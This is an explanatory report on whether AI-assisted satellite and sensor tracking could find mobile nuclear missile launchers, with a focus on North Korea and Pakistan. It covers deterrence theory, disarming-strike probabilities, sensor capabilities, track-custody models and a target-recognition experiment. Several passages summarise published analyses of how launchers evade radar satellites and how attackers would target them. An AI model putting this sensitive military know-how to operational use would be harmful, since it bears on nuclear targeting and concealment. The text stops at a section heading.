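# AI-Enabled Tracking of Mobile Missiles and the Survivability of Small Nuclear Arsenals

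## Why do small nuclear arsenals depend on hiding?

AI-enabled tracking of mobile missiles uses software to search satellite pictures, radar returns, drone video and intercepted signals for the vehicles that carry nuclear missiles, quickly enough for an opponent to strike those vehicles before they fire. It most affects countries with few nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that North Korea had about 60 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026. The United States and Russia hold several thousand each. North Korea and Pakistan protect their weapons largely by moving and hiding them. Specialists disagree about whether anyone can build a tracking system good enough to overcome these defenses, but fear of such a system may already change how a government behaves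 in a crisis.

### Second strikes and how to protect them

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. A government that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike would have little to fear from attacking, but it has strong reason to hold off if it expects some of them to survive and hit its cities. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or economy, and a disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the victim unable to respond with nuclear weapons. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of an arsenal survives an attack to retaliate. How much is enough depends on what losses the attacker would accept, which no one can determine from warhead counts.

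In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways a state can protect its nuclear forces. It can harden them by putting missiles in reinforced silos and bunkers, conceal them, or build so many weapons of such different kinds that no attack will destroy them all.

Hardening now offers much less protection against a well-equipped attacker. Lieber and Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If each shot is independent, an attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 warheads to match the chance that one gives today. Silos also don't move, so an attacker has to find each one only once.

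Surviving an attack by having many warheads is no easier for a small state. A force of 1,000 warheads that loses 95% still has 50, while a force of 60 has three left. Building more warheads takes more fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium at a weapon's core), which a poor country produces slowly.

States with small arsenals therefore have to hide their missiles, mostly on land. The big powers hide missiles in submarines, but *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026), from 38North, a website that specialises in North Korea, explains why that would work badly for the country. Its submarines are far too noisy to escape American and South Korean hunters, and a navy can typically keep only one boat on patrol for every three it owns. Its aircraft are obsolescent. A road-mobile launcher is essentially a big truck, and North Korea already ran a large force of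 them for conventional missiles when it acquired nuclear weapons. Pakistan has aircraft that probably have a nuclear role, but they fly from known airfields, and its submarine-launched missile is still in development. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) calls mobile missiles "the bedrock of deterrence" in the newer nuclear states.

A mobile launcher, which specialists call a transporter erector launcher (TEL), carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. It has no concrete around it, so an opponent who knows where it is can destroy it with an ordinary guided bomb. Its safety in the field therefore depends almost entirely on the opponent not knowing its location.

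### What a launcher does

A launcher spends most of its time in a garrison or a tunnel. *Undeclared North Korea* (2025), a study of one base by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, illustrates what happens when it leaves. The base, at Sinpung-dong near the Chinese border, probably houses six to nine launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States. Two shelters near the tunnel entrance are cut into the mountainside and open at both ends. Crews can arm, fuel and check a missile inside them. In a crisis, the launcher would leave the base, meet a separate unit that brings the warhead, and drive to one of several scattered firing sites that the army has already surveyed. The crew would then raise the missile and fire, or wait under cover for the order.

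After a launch, the crew has good reason to drive off at once, because the flash and smoke reveal the launcher's position. Pakistan's government says its short-range Nasr missile has "shoot and scoot attributes" (quoted in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*). A launcher that escapes can reload and fire again if another missile is available. A disarming strike, however, has to destroy the launcher before it fires its first missile.

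A mobile launcher's risk changes as it moves from its tunnel to a hide site. In the tunnel it is protected by rock, but the opponent may well know where the tunnel is. On the road it is in the open. At a hide site it is stationary and under cover, and the opponent has to search the whole countryside for it. The most dangerous moment may be when it leaves the base. CSIS found two unusual earth-banked structures at Sinpung-dong and considered whether North Korea had intended them as emergency launch positions, which would spare its launchers the danger of deploying, though they may only be unfinished warehouses. 38 North judges North Korea's launchers "highly survivable", but only "once dispersed to the field". A surprise attack on launchers in garrison is a different military problem from a hunt for launchers that left a week ago, so an estimate for one is of little use for the other.

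### Liquid and solid fuel

A missile's fuel affects how long its launcher stays exposed and how many vehicles must travel with it. Manufacturers cast solid propellant into the missile, so the crew has nothing to load. Liquid propellant must be loaded before launch, and with older designs that can mean parking fuel and oxidiser trucks beside the launcher in the field. Kristensen and colleagues point out that this makes Pakistan's liquid-fuelled Ghauri, which Pakistani engineers derived from North Korea's Nodong, more vulnerable than the country's solid-fuelled missiles.

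Analysts disagree about how far this holds for newer missiles. The Open Nuclear Network's *The DPRK's First Solid-Propellant ICBM Launch* estimates that the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which North Korea first flew in April 2023, could save several hours of launch preparation. 38 North's *North Korea’s New HS-18 Makes a Solid but Incremental Contribution* (2023) argues that the country's current liquid-fuelled ICBMs don't need those hours either. They burn propellants that the United States and the Soviet Union developed in the 1960s so that missiles could stand ready for years. North Korea could fuel them days or weeks before they leave base, and once fuelled, they can launch as fast as solid-fuelled missiles. State media have also mentioned a "fuel ampoule", which suggests that the Hwasong-15 leaves the factory already fuelled and sealed.

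On this account, solid fuel allows a smaller convoy, which is easier to hide, and crews need not worry about toxic leaks on rough roads. 38 North's argument is more convincing for the newest missiles, although its evidence for factory fuelling is a few phrases in official announcements. The hours spent fuelling still matter for the many older missiles. Kristensen and Korda list more than 100 launchers for one of these, the Nodong.

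### Counting warheads, missiles and launchers

A warhead is the explosive device, a missile carries it, and a launcher fires the missile and may be reloaded to fire another. The numbers of warheads, missiles and launchers in an arsenal can differ a good deal, and official statements often fail to distinguish them.

Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Pakistan's weapon-grade uranium and plutonium could in theory make about 300 to 570 warheads. They put the real number near 170, partly because Pakistan probably keeps some material in reserve and has too few launchers for several hundred warheads. Kristensen and Korda assign 126 of the 170 to land-based launchers, 36 to aircraft and about eight to missiles not yet in service. They also list 126 land-based launchers, but the two counts match because they assume one warhead per launcher, and some launchers may have reloads. All of the missile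 types can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Pakistan stores its nuclear warheads separately.

Largely the same people produced both estimates, so their agreement on 170 doesn't independently confirm the figure. Kristensen and Korda write the SIPRI chapter and also lead the Nuclear Notebook, the series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that includes the Pakistan study.

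Estimates for North Korea vary much more. Kristensen and Korda think it has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 90. The July 2024 Nuclear Notebook, announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024), estimated that it had assembled about 50. In August 2026 President Trump gave a figure of 57, and South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Ahn later explained that this number came from a private research institute and was not an official assessment, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports a higher estimate from the Korea Institute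 for Defense Analyses in Seoul, of 115 to 131 uranium warheads and 15 to 19 plutonium ones. Much of the uncertainty is about North Korea's stock of highly enriched uranium, which an appendix to the SIPRI chapter estimates at 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

The number of launchers is also uncertain. Kristensen and Korda leave most of North Korea's launcher counts blank. 38 North estimates that the country has at least 10 ICBMs, probably a similar number of intermediate-range missiles, and several hundred shorter-range missiles on more than 200 launchers. It thinks the ICBMs almost certainly have nuclear warheads, whereas Kristensen and Korda see no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for them. If the longer-range missiles take about 20 of the 60 warheads, at most about 40 remain for the more than 200 shorter-range launchers. An attacker who cannot tell which of these launchers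 are nuclear has to target all of them, so the conventional ones in effect serve as decoys.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, and on average 2.5 launchers survive. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60%. To be 90% sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs about 99.8% per launcher.

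| Nuclear launchers | Chance of destroying all, at 95% each | Average survivors | Chance of destroying all, at 99% each | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 8% | 2.5 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 126 | 0.2% | 6.3 | 28% | 1.3 |

The last row uses SIPRI's figure for Pakistan's land-based launchers. The first row is close to the low end of the range for North Korea's ICBMs. An attacker that cares only about missiles that can reach its own territory has far fewer targets.

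Even a 95% chance of destroying a launcher is hard to achieve. The attacker must find the launcher, recognise it, still know where it is when the weapon arrives, and then hit it. If those four steps are independent and equally hard, each must succeed about 98.7% of the time.

A surviving launcher still needs a warhead, an order, a working missile and a path through missile defences. If half of the survivors lack at least one of these, the attacker in the 50-launcher case escapes retaliation about 28% of the time, up from 8%.

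This reasoning assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The launchers at Sinpung-dong share one underground facility with two known entrances, so an attacker who blocks both may trap them all. If the 50 hypothetical launchers were divided evenly among ten tunnels, and the attacker had a 95% chance of sealing each tunnel, the average number of survivors would still be 2.5, but the chance of losing all 50 would rise from 8% to 60%. Keeping warheads in a few central stores creates the same weakness, as does a command system that can fail everywhere at once. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 AND CRISIS INSTABILITY* identifies nuclear command and communications as a part of the arsenal that new technology has made especially vulnerable.

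Bad intelligence also makes the outcomes correlated, and here the attacker bears the risk. Suppose its intelligence is accurate nine times in ten, giving it a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. One time in ten, the other side has had warning and moved its launchers, and the chance falls to 59%. The average is again 95% per launcher, with 2.5 survivors. But now the attacker destroys every launcher about 54% of the time and, one time in ten, leaves around 20 intact. A president told only "95% per launcher" would not know which of these gambles the attack involved.

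### Being able to disarm, and seeming able to

The two governments would interpret that 8% differently. The attacker would see a 92% chance that at least one nuclear launcher survives, which should deter it if it has a choice. The defender would expect to lose 95% of its force, and the surviving launchers might have no orders. It also knows that the attacker might strike even without expecting to destroy every launcher. A government convinced that nuclear war is about to start anyway could strike to reduce the harm to its own people by cutting 50 launchers to two or three. Strategists call this damage limitation. The defender may therefore fear a strike that would be too risky to make sense in peacetime, and that fear would create pressure to use its weapons before losing them.

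The defender cannot inspect its rival's satellites and software to see how good they are, but the public technical evidence is mildly reassuring. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modelled the tracking of launchers by radar satellites alone. It found that this would take 50 or more satellites, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures would defeat the system. MacDonald's 2023 seminar paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars underestimate survivability because they assume the hiding side will operate its launchers badly.

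Governments may act before that argument is settled. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts that better tracking will lead to arms races, since a larger force is one way to offset it. According to an assessment cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026), North Korea is already dispersing its nuclear forces and loosening central control over them, though the stated aim is readiness rather than evading any particular sensor. If MacDonald is right, a state that builds more missiles for fear of radar satellites is building more than its safety requires, but leaders in Pyongyang or Islamabad may see that as a smaller mistake than building too few.

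## How would a surveillance system find and follow a mobile launcher?

To destroy a launcher in the field, an attacker has to know where it will be when the weapon lands, which may be half an hour after a sensor last detected it. The attack depends on a series of steps. Analysts learn where the launchers are based and how their crews operate. A sensor detects a vehicle, and an analyst or a computer program identifies it as a launcher. The system then keeps track custody, meaning that it follows that vehicle closely enough to know where it is now, and passes coordinates to a weapon. The weapon has to arrive in time and hit, and another sensor has to check the result. If any step fails, the launcher may survive, or the attacker may not know whether it has.

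### From the garrison to the strike

An attacker spends years studying the bases, mostly in peacetime. Satellites repeatedly photograph garrisons, tunnel entrances and roads, and analysts work out which routes a launcher could use. Much depends on the size of the missile, because a heavier launcher can use fewer roads and bridges, which leaves the attacker less ground to search. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes loaded, close to the most that Chinese rules allow on ordinary roads. Li suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to keep it that light.

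Launchers also travel in convoys. The Foreign Policy Research Institute noted in 2016 that a convoy needs guards with their own vehicles, and that the guards and the separate warhead crew add to the radio and telephone traffic. An opponent can intercept this traffic and follow the vehicles with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phones. But the habits that analysts observe in peacetime may not hold in a war. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that a state may never rehearse its full set of countermeasures where others can watch.

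To detect a launcher, a sensor must be pointed at the right place at the right time, and the wider the area it covers, the less detail it captures. A radar satellite can sweep a broad strip coarsely or hold its beam on one spot for a sharp image. Identification needs detail that a wide search usually lacks. Moving-target radar, for instance, shows only where an object is and how it is moving. *Seize the Highest Hill*, an article in the *Air & Space Power Journal*, describes how air surveillance teams, who have the same difficulty with aircraft, supplement their sensor data with the signals that cooperating aircraft send to identify themselves. A missile truck sends no such signal, so a second sensor has to photograph it, and software or an analyst has to distinguish it from a fuel tanker or a decoy.

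After the system identifies a launcher, the launcher can keep moving while the data is delivered and a missile flies toward it. The deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, said its newer satellites have cut the time between collecting data and delivering it from hours to "single digit" minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. Li gives a flight time of 14 minutes for a submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 km away. If delivering the data takes six minutes, the total is 20 minutes, not counting the time needed to decide whether to fire, and a launcher moving at 40 km/h would travel 13 km. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h from 400 km away needs half an hour for the flight alone.

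The attacker can shorten the delay by keeping armed aircraft nearby, which requires control of the air, or by using weapons that accept new coordinates in flight. It can also wait for the launcher to stop. Li cites a Chinese account of an exercise in which a crew launched 27 minutes after it began preparing. A launcher that stands still for that long is no harder to hit than a building if a sensor detects it near the start.

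Checking whether the target was destroyed matters more in a disarming strike than in an ordinary air campaign, because any launcher that survives may fire within the hour. A commander in a long conventional war can look again the next day and send another aircraft. After a disarming strike, the attacker has to look again almost immediately, through smoke and dust, and distinguish a wrecked launcher from a wrecked decoy.

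### What each sensor can see

Optical satellite images are the easiest to interpret, and the satellites have become small and cheap. Fetter and Sankaran describe the American company Planet's 21 SkySats, which each weigh 110 kg, cost less than $5 million and show details half a metre across. Together they pass over a given place about six times a day, and Planet plans to raise that to as many as 30. The company also has 150 or more shoebox-sized Doves, which photograph the whole Earth daily, but at 4-metre resolution. An 18-metre launcher would appear four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

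Optical satellites can see land only about 30% of the time because of darkness and cloud. An attacker who needs to see several places at once has far fewer usable hours. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were in daylight and reasonably clear for only 64 of 8,760 hours. Those bases are thousands of kilometres apart, so their weather is nearly unrelated. Clear skies would coincide more often in a country as small as North Korea, though night would still cover the whole country at once.

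Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground at night and through cloud, using the satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna. The first SAR satellite, Seasat, could show details as small as 25 metres in 1978. The Finnish company ICEYE's satellites show details as small as 25 centimetres, weigh 85 kg and cost $5 million to $10 million each. SAR works best on stationary objects, so it is good at finding launchers parked in the open, but it can't detect those inside tunnels.

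Moving-target radar (GMTI) depends on the Doppler effect. An echo from a truck driving towards the radar comes back at a slightly higher frequency than an echo from the ground around it, and one from a truck driving away comes back at a lower frequency. The radar filters out echoes that match the ground's, so it detects moving vehicles but loses a truck that stops. The method is harder from orbit, because the satellite's own speed of about 7 km a second shifts the frequency far more than the truck's does. Even so, Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected passenger vehicles at speeds as low as 8 km/h.

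Drones and aircraft carry the same sensors far closer to the target, so the sensors need much less power. They can also watch one district for hours. The American JSTARS aircraft tracked ground vehicles this way from 1991. But the target country won't let them fly overhead in peacetime, and its air defences can shoot them down in a war. An aircraft that stays outside the border views the ground at a shallow angle, so hills hide much of it.

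Signals-intelligence satellites detect radio and radar transmissions. Comparing the signals that several of them receive can reveal where a transmitter is, over a very large area and in any weather, but only if someone transmits. To avoid being located, crews can use landlines, lasers or very short radio bursts. Ground sensors beside a road pick up the vibration and noise of a heavy vehicle, even under trees. Each sensor covers only one stretch of road, and agents or special forces have to hide it there.

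| Sensor | Coverage and detail | Night and cloud | How a launcher escapes it | Exposure to air defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | 0.5 m over chosen places; 4 m over the whole Earth daily | Fails in both | Roofs, trees, camouflage | Out of reach |
| SAR satellites | 0.25 m on one spot; much coarser in wide scans | Works in both | Tunnels, roofs, steep or wooded ground | Out of reach |
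| Moving-target radar satellites | Wide areas; position and speed, no picture | Works in both | Stopping, or driving across the line of sight | Out of reach |
| Drones and radar aircraft | One district, in fine detail | Radar works in both; cloud hampers cameras | Hills and tunnels | High |
| Signals-intelligence satellites | Very wide; a location, no picture | Works in both | Radio silence, landlines | Out of reach |
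| Ground sensors | One stretch of road | Works in both | Another road | None, though patrols can find them |

Ordinary air defences cannot reach satellites. A few states have anti-satellite weapons, but neither North Korea nor Pakistan has demonstrated one.

### How far a launcher gets between looks

Revisit time is the interval between one look at a place and the next. Suppose a satellite sees a launcher, which then drives at up to 40 km/h for 15 minutes. The launcher could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square km. Because the radius grows in proportion to time, doubling the revisit time quadruples the area to search.

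A launcher this heavy mostly has to stay on roads, which greatly reduces the area to search. Li used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 km of standard road per square km, which puts about 53 km of road inside the circle. If the launcher was last seen on a mountain road with no turnoffs, only 20 km of road need to be searched, 10 km in each direction.

| Time since last look | Furthest distance at 40 km/h | Area | Road to search, at 0.17 km per square km |
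|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 square km | 6 km |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 53 km |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 square km | 855 km |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,400 square km | 13,700 km |

The SkySats pass over six times a day, so the average gap is four hours. In that time a launcher could reach anywhere in a circle about two-thirds the size of North Korea. This area is an upper limit, since roads bend and crews don't drive at top speed in a straight line. Even so, a search that takes minutes after a short gap has to cover much of the country after a long one.

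How much uncertainty an attacker can tolerate depends on its weapon. A guided bomb destroys a launcher only within tens of metres, so an attacker using one needs the launcher's actual position. Li, citing an American study, says a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical mobile launcher within 2.875 km. One warhead would therefore cover 5.75 km of road, and about nine would cover the 53 km. An attacker willing to use that many nuclear weapons against one truck can use a position that is 15 minutes old, which is too old for an attacker using only conventional weapons.

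### How long a track lasts

Maintaining track custody, which means following a launcher without a break, requires the system to succeed at every look. A system that looks every ten minutes looks 144 times a day. If each look succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of an unbroken 24-hour track is 0.99^144, or about 23.5%. The track has an even chance of breaking within 11.5 hours. For a 95% chance of lasting the day, each look would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time.

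Following a whole force is far harder than following one launcher. If a system has a 99% chance of keeping track of each launcher at each look, its chance of following all ten launchers in a force throughout the day is about one in two million.

That figure exaggerates the attacker's problem, because a system that loses a launcher can find it again. At the same 1% failure rate, a track lasts nearly 17 hours on average. If finding the launcher again takes four hours on average, the system is tracking any given launcher about 81% of the time, and all ten at once about 12% of the time. An attacker who could choose the moment might wait until the system is tracking all ten, but a government in a crisis often can't wait. It also can't be sure that the system is tracking all ten, because after every break the system may have picked up the wrong truck.

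The assumption that looks are independent is also doubtful. Cloud or a jammer can spoil many looks together, which tends to make failures last longer. But a launcher parked in a tunnel doesn't need a fresh identification every ten minutes. The attacker only has to be sure that nothing has come out, so a few well-placed sensors at the entrance may maintain custody with fewer resources than these calculations suggest.

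### What the models find

Li's paper treats two cases. In the first, the United States knows where all of China's launchers are when it fires. Li assumes 20 DF-31s, already on the move because of a crisis, that can drive for 14 minutes while the warheads are in flight. The attacker needs two warheads per launcher to cover the roads within reach if the launchers drive at 20 km/h, and eight at 40 km/h. Those numbers double where roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole area. At 90 km/h, which Li considers technically challenging for such vehicles, the attacker needs 40 to 80 per launcher. The United States then had 1,632 warheads of the relevant type on its submarines, enough for 20 launchers even at 80 each, so driving would not save a force this small if the attacker knew its position.

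The number of warheads the attacker needs rises quickly as the launcher's last known position gets older. If the attacker last observed the launcher 15 minutes before the submarine fired its missiles, the launcher has 29 minutes to move instead of 14. At 40 km/h, by Li's method, the attacker then needs about 35 warheads to target it instead of eight.

In Li's second case, China occasionally moves its launchers in peacetime and hides them at new sites. The United States tries to follow them with 21 radar satellites orbiting at 1,000 km, a design the Pentagon was considering. Each satellite would watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. Li found several simple ways to break the track.

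Buildings can block a radar satellite's view of a launcher. In one example, a launcher 3.1 metres high and 2.5 metres wide drives 3 metres from a row of three-storey buildings 10 metres high. A satellite on the far side of the buildings can see it only when the satellite's angle above the horizon is greater than θ, where tan θ = (10 − 3.1) / (2.5 + 3), which gives about 51 degrees. The radar also can't see the launcher from almost directly overhead, at angles above 70 degrees. This leaves only angles between 51 and 70 degrees, and Li put the chance of seeing the launcher at less than one in four. On a road with trees on both sides, the chance was close to zero.

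Turning corners also helps a launcher evade radar. Moving-target radar measures only speed towards or away from itself, and the planned system could not detect speeds below 2.4 km/h. The radar would therefore lose a launcher travelling at 20 km/h when its course is within about 7 degrees of a right angle to the radar's line of sight, which happens at some point in almost every turn. If the launcher then holds that course, it stays undetected for 36 to 100 seconds and covers 200 to 560 metres. The radar would pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction the launcher may reappear among a dozen trucks, and the radar may be unable to tell which one it is.

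The crew could also put a flat-sided cover over the vehicle, so that most of the radar energy bounces away from the satellite. Li calculated that the same coverage would then require 50 satellites instead of 21 if the cover cuts the launcher's radar reflection to a fifth, and 200 if it cuts it to a fiftieth.

Li's geometry still holds, but it describes a system in which usually only one satellite at a time looks at the launcher. A wall that blocks the view from the east does not block the view of a second satellite in the west. Li acknowledged this and named more satellites and more powerful radars as the remedy, but judged both too expensive. Launch and manufacturing costs have fallen steeply since then. Li also largely excluded the other sensors from the tracking problem, assuming that China would move its launchers in bad weather.

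MacDonald's thesis simulates satellite constellations, using repeated random trials to estimate how often each would detect a launcher. It models how uncertainty about the launcher's location grows between detections, then lays a pattern of warheads over the uncertain area. The number of satellites needed depends on how many warheads the attacker can use, so the result of 50 or more satellites depends on the conditions. This approach is better than asking whether a satellite can detect a truck, because it connects the quality of the search to the success of the attack.

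The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, a research proposal, explains the reasoning behind this kind of model. The attacker's knowledge is a probability distribution, a map of how likely the launcher is to be at each place. An image that shows no launcher still improves the map. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be on any of three roads, and a satellite that detects 90% of the launchers in its view checks two of the roads and sees nothing. The chance that the launcher is on the third road rises from 33% to 83%. The side hiding the launcher tries to spread the probability out again, and does this best by moving only when no sensor is overhead.

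Anyone can predict a satellite's orbit, so a launcher can time its moves to avoid being seen. The proposal argues that a regular gap of tens of minutes lets a launcher drive tens of kilometres and hide before the next satellite arrives, and that it can do this in every gap. It also finds that 21 satellites leave significant gaps. An attacker who wants to strike the entire force at once must first follow it for days or weeks, in all weather. Only radar can search wide areas at night under cloud, so defeating the radar is enough to defeat the system. The proposal calls these findings preliminary, but MacDonald's 2023 paper reached much the same conclusion.

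The argument assumes that crews know the orbits, receive the timetable and stick to it under the stress of an approaching war. Satellites can also adjust their orbits slightly, which Li thought might make the predictions unreliable. Crews could not avoid satellites this way if a constellation were large enough to leave no gaps in coverage.

To examine how much survivability a state needs, Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three years China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", yet China lived with that for decades. Wu infers that Chinese leaders set a very low bar for effective deterrence and relied on the attacker's uncertainty. If North Korea and Pakistan think the same way, tracking would have to become nearly perfect before it undermined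 their deterrents. But leaders who expect an attack may be less willing to accept the risk that they couldn't retaliate.

Other analysts expect the searchers to win. In *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, Townsend (2021) wrote that satellites would soon allow near-real-time observation of forces "anywhere, at any time, and under any conditions". Lieber and Press also think counterforce technology favours the attacker, although the Stanton proposal argues that they overestimate what radar satellites can do. Falling satellite prices are the best argument for their view. MacDonald's estimate of a few hundred billion dollars for 50 or more satellites implies several billion apiece, whereas an ICEYE satellite costs less than $10 million.

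The comparison makes the small satellites look better than they are, however. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each one surveys about one-hundredth of the area covered by each radar satellite in a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study, which put the cost of each additional satellite at about $1 billion. A hundred ICEYEs cost $500 million to $1 billion, so an attacker could search only slightly more area per dollar. It would also get shorter gaps between observations and more viewing angles. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently, though the software would still have to pick out the launchers.

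### American satellites in 2025 and 2026

The United States has wanted moving-target radar in orbit since the 1990s. Congress ended one programme, Discoverer II, in 2000 because of uncertain costs, and a later one also failed. The most capable option in the Budget Office's study, 21 satellites, would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, the satellites could have observed fairly fast-moving targets in a given area only 40% to 67% of the time.

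The number of satellites has grown. The NRO (2025) says it put more than 200 into orbit in the two years to December 2025, most of them small and part of what it calls its proliferated architecture. It acknowledges that they collect less detail than its large traditional satellites, which it will keep building. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the small satellites had made more than 160,000 collections by then, and that the agency expects delivery times to fall from minutes to seconds. The NRO (2026) has since announced the fourteenth launch for this constellation and operational contracts for commercial radar and radio-frequency data.

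The NRO's two hundred satellites can't be compared directly with MacDonald's threshold of 50, because they carry a mixture of payloads, including communications, and the agency hasn't disclosed how many carry radar or how powerful the radars are. In August 2025 the Space Force clarified a general's remarks about satellites due for launch within the following year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that these satellites could "enable" the tracking of moving ground targets, but that this was not their purpose and that dedicated satellites might start launching as soon as 2028. Christopher Scolese, then the NRO's director, was more optimistic. He said in Defense Daily's *More Satellites Allowing NRO To Transition From Demonstrations To Operations* that prototypes had shown they could detect and track moving ground targets, and that the agency was ready to begin operating the capability. Both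 statements can be true, since tracking some vehicles in an exercise is much easier than continuously tracking a hidden force for weeks.

The Space Force is preparing for the dedicated satellites. On 31 July 2026 it activated the 77th Surveillance Squadron to run the space-based tracking mission (Ayre 2026, *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*). The squadron will keep adding staff through 2028 (Edwards 2026, *Space Force Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron for Space-Based Target Tracking*), and a joint centre in Springfield, Virginia, will process the data. A separate $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX is for tracking aircraft and does not directly help the search for trucks (Space Systems Command, *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*).

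Spending on ground tracking is small compared with MacDonald's estimate. Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account* reports that the Space Force asked for more than $1 billion in research funding for fiscal 2026. Congressional appropriators cut that to $719 million and moved another $189.5 million into procurement. The NRO's contribution is secret, so the total could be much larger.

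The planned size of the constellation is also classified. An NRO official said it will depend on how often users need to see their targets (Defense Daily, *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*). Hourly passes may be enough to follow an armoured division, but a launcher could be 40 km away by the next pass. GovExec (2025) reports that the capability will go first to a squadron in Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes North Korea but not Pakistan.

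## What does machine analysis add, and where does it fail?

More satellites and drones produce more pictures, and people can't examine them all. The Pentagon had this problem with drone video by 2017. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes a case in which five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, can search a province in hours. But an attacker planning a disarming strike also needs to know how many launchers the software has missed and how many of its alerts are real.

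### How a detector works

Engineers start with images that people have labelled as containing a launcher or not. A neural network, which is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, turns the pixels of each image into a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares the score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the training images. The engineers then test the network on labelled images they kept out of training.

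One common way to search a wide area is to cut the image into small overlapping windows and have software score each one. Any window that scores above a threshold set by the operators produces an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also raises more false alarms. Recall is the share of real launchers that the software finds, and precision is the share of alerts that are real. A disarming strike needs very high recall, because any launcher the software misses may fire. It also needs enough precision that the attacker doesn't run out of weapons or time.

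Machine analysis of radar images usually has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which identifies what each one is.

### A search for missile sites in China

The best-documented public experiment is almost a decade old. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a neural network could help people find air-defence sites, which typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a control position. The team had only 94 Chinese examples from outside the search area, so it rotated, mirrored and shifted them to make almost 900,000 training images. It also gave the network four pictures of nearby land without a site for every picture of a site.

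The network then searched 88,643 square km of south-eastern China, at a resolution of about a metre, in 19.7 million overlapping windows. This took about 13 hours. It flagged 9,278 windows, which a second program merged into 2,079 candidate locations. The area contained 16 real sites.

Four people with no experience of satellite imagery reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or a little over a second per candidate. Three students with hundreds of hours of experience had taken about 57 hours on average to search the same area by eye. The software therefore cut human search time by a factor of about 81. Both groups scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Two more experienced reviewers, also using the software, found 15 of the 16 sites and accepted no false ones.

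The reviewers could not have found the sixteenth air-defence site, because the merging program had already discarded it. The network had detected the site with 99.999% confidence, but in only one window, and the program treated isolated detections as probable noise. Missing one site in 16 is a good result for a list of air defences, but if the 16 had been nuclear launchers, the same omission would have left one able to fire.

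### Why launchers are harder than sites

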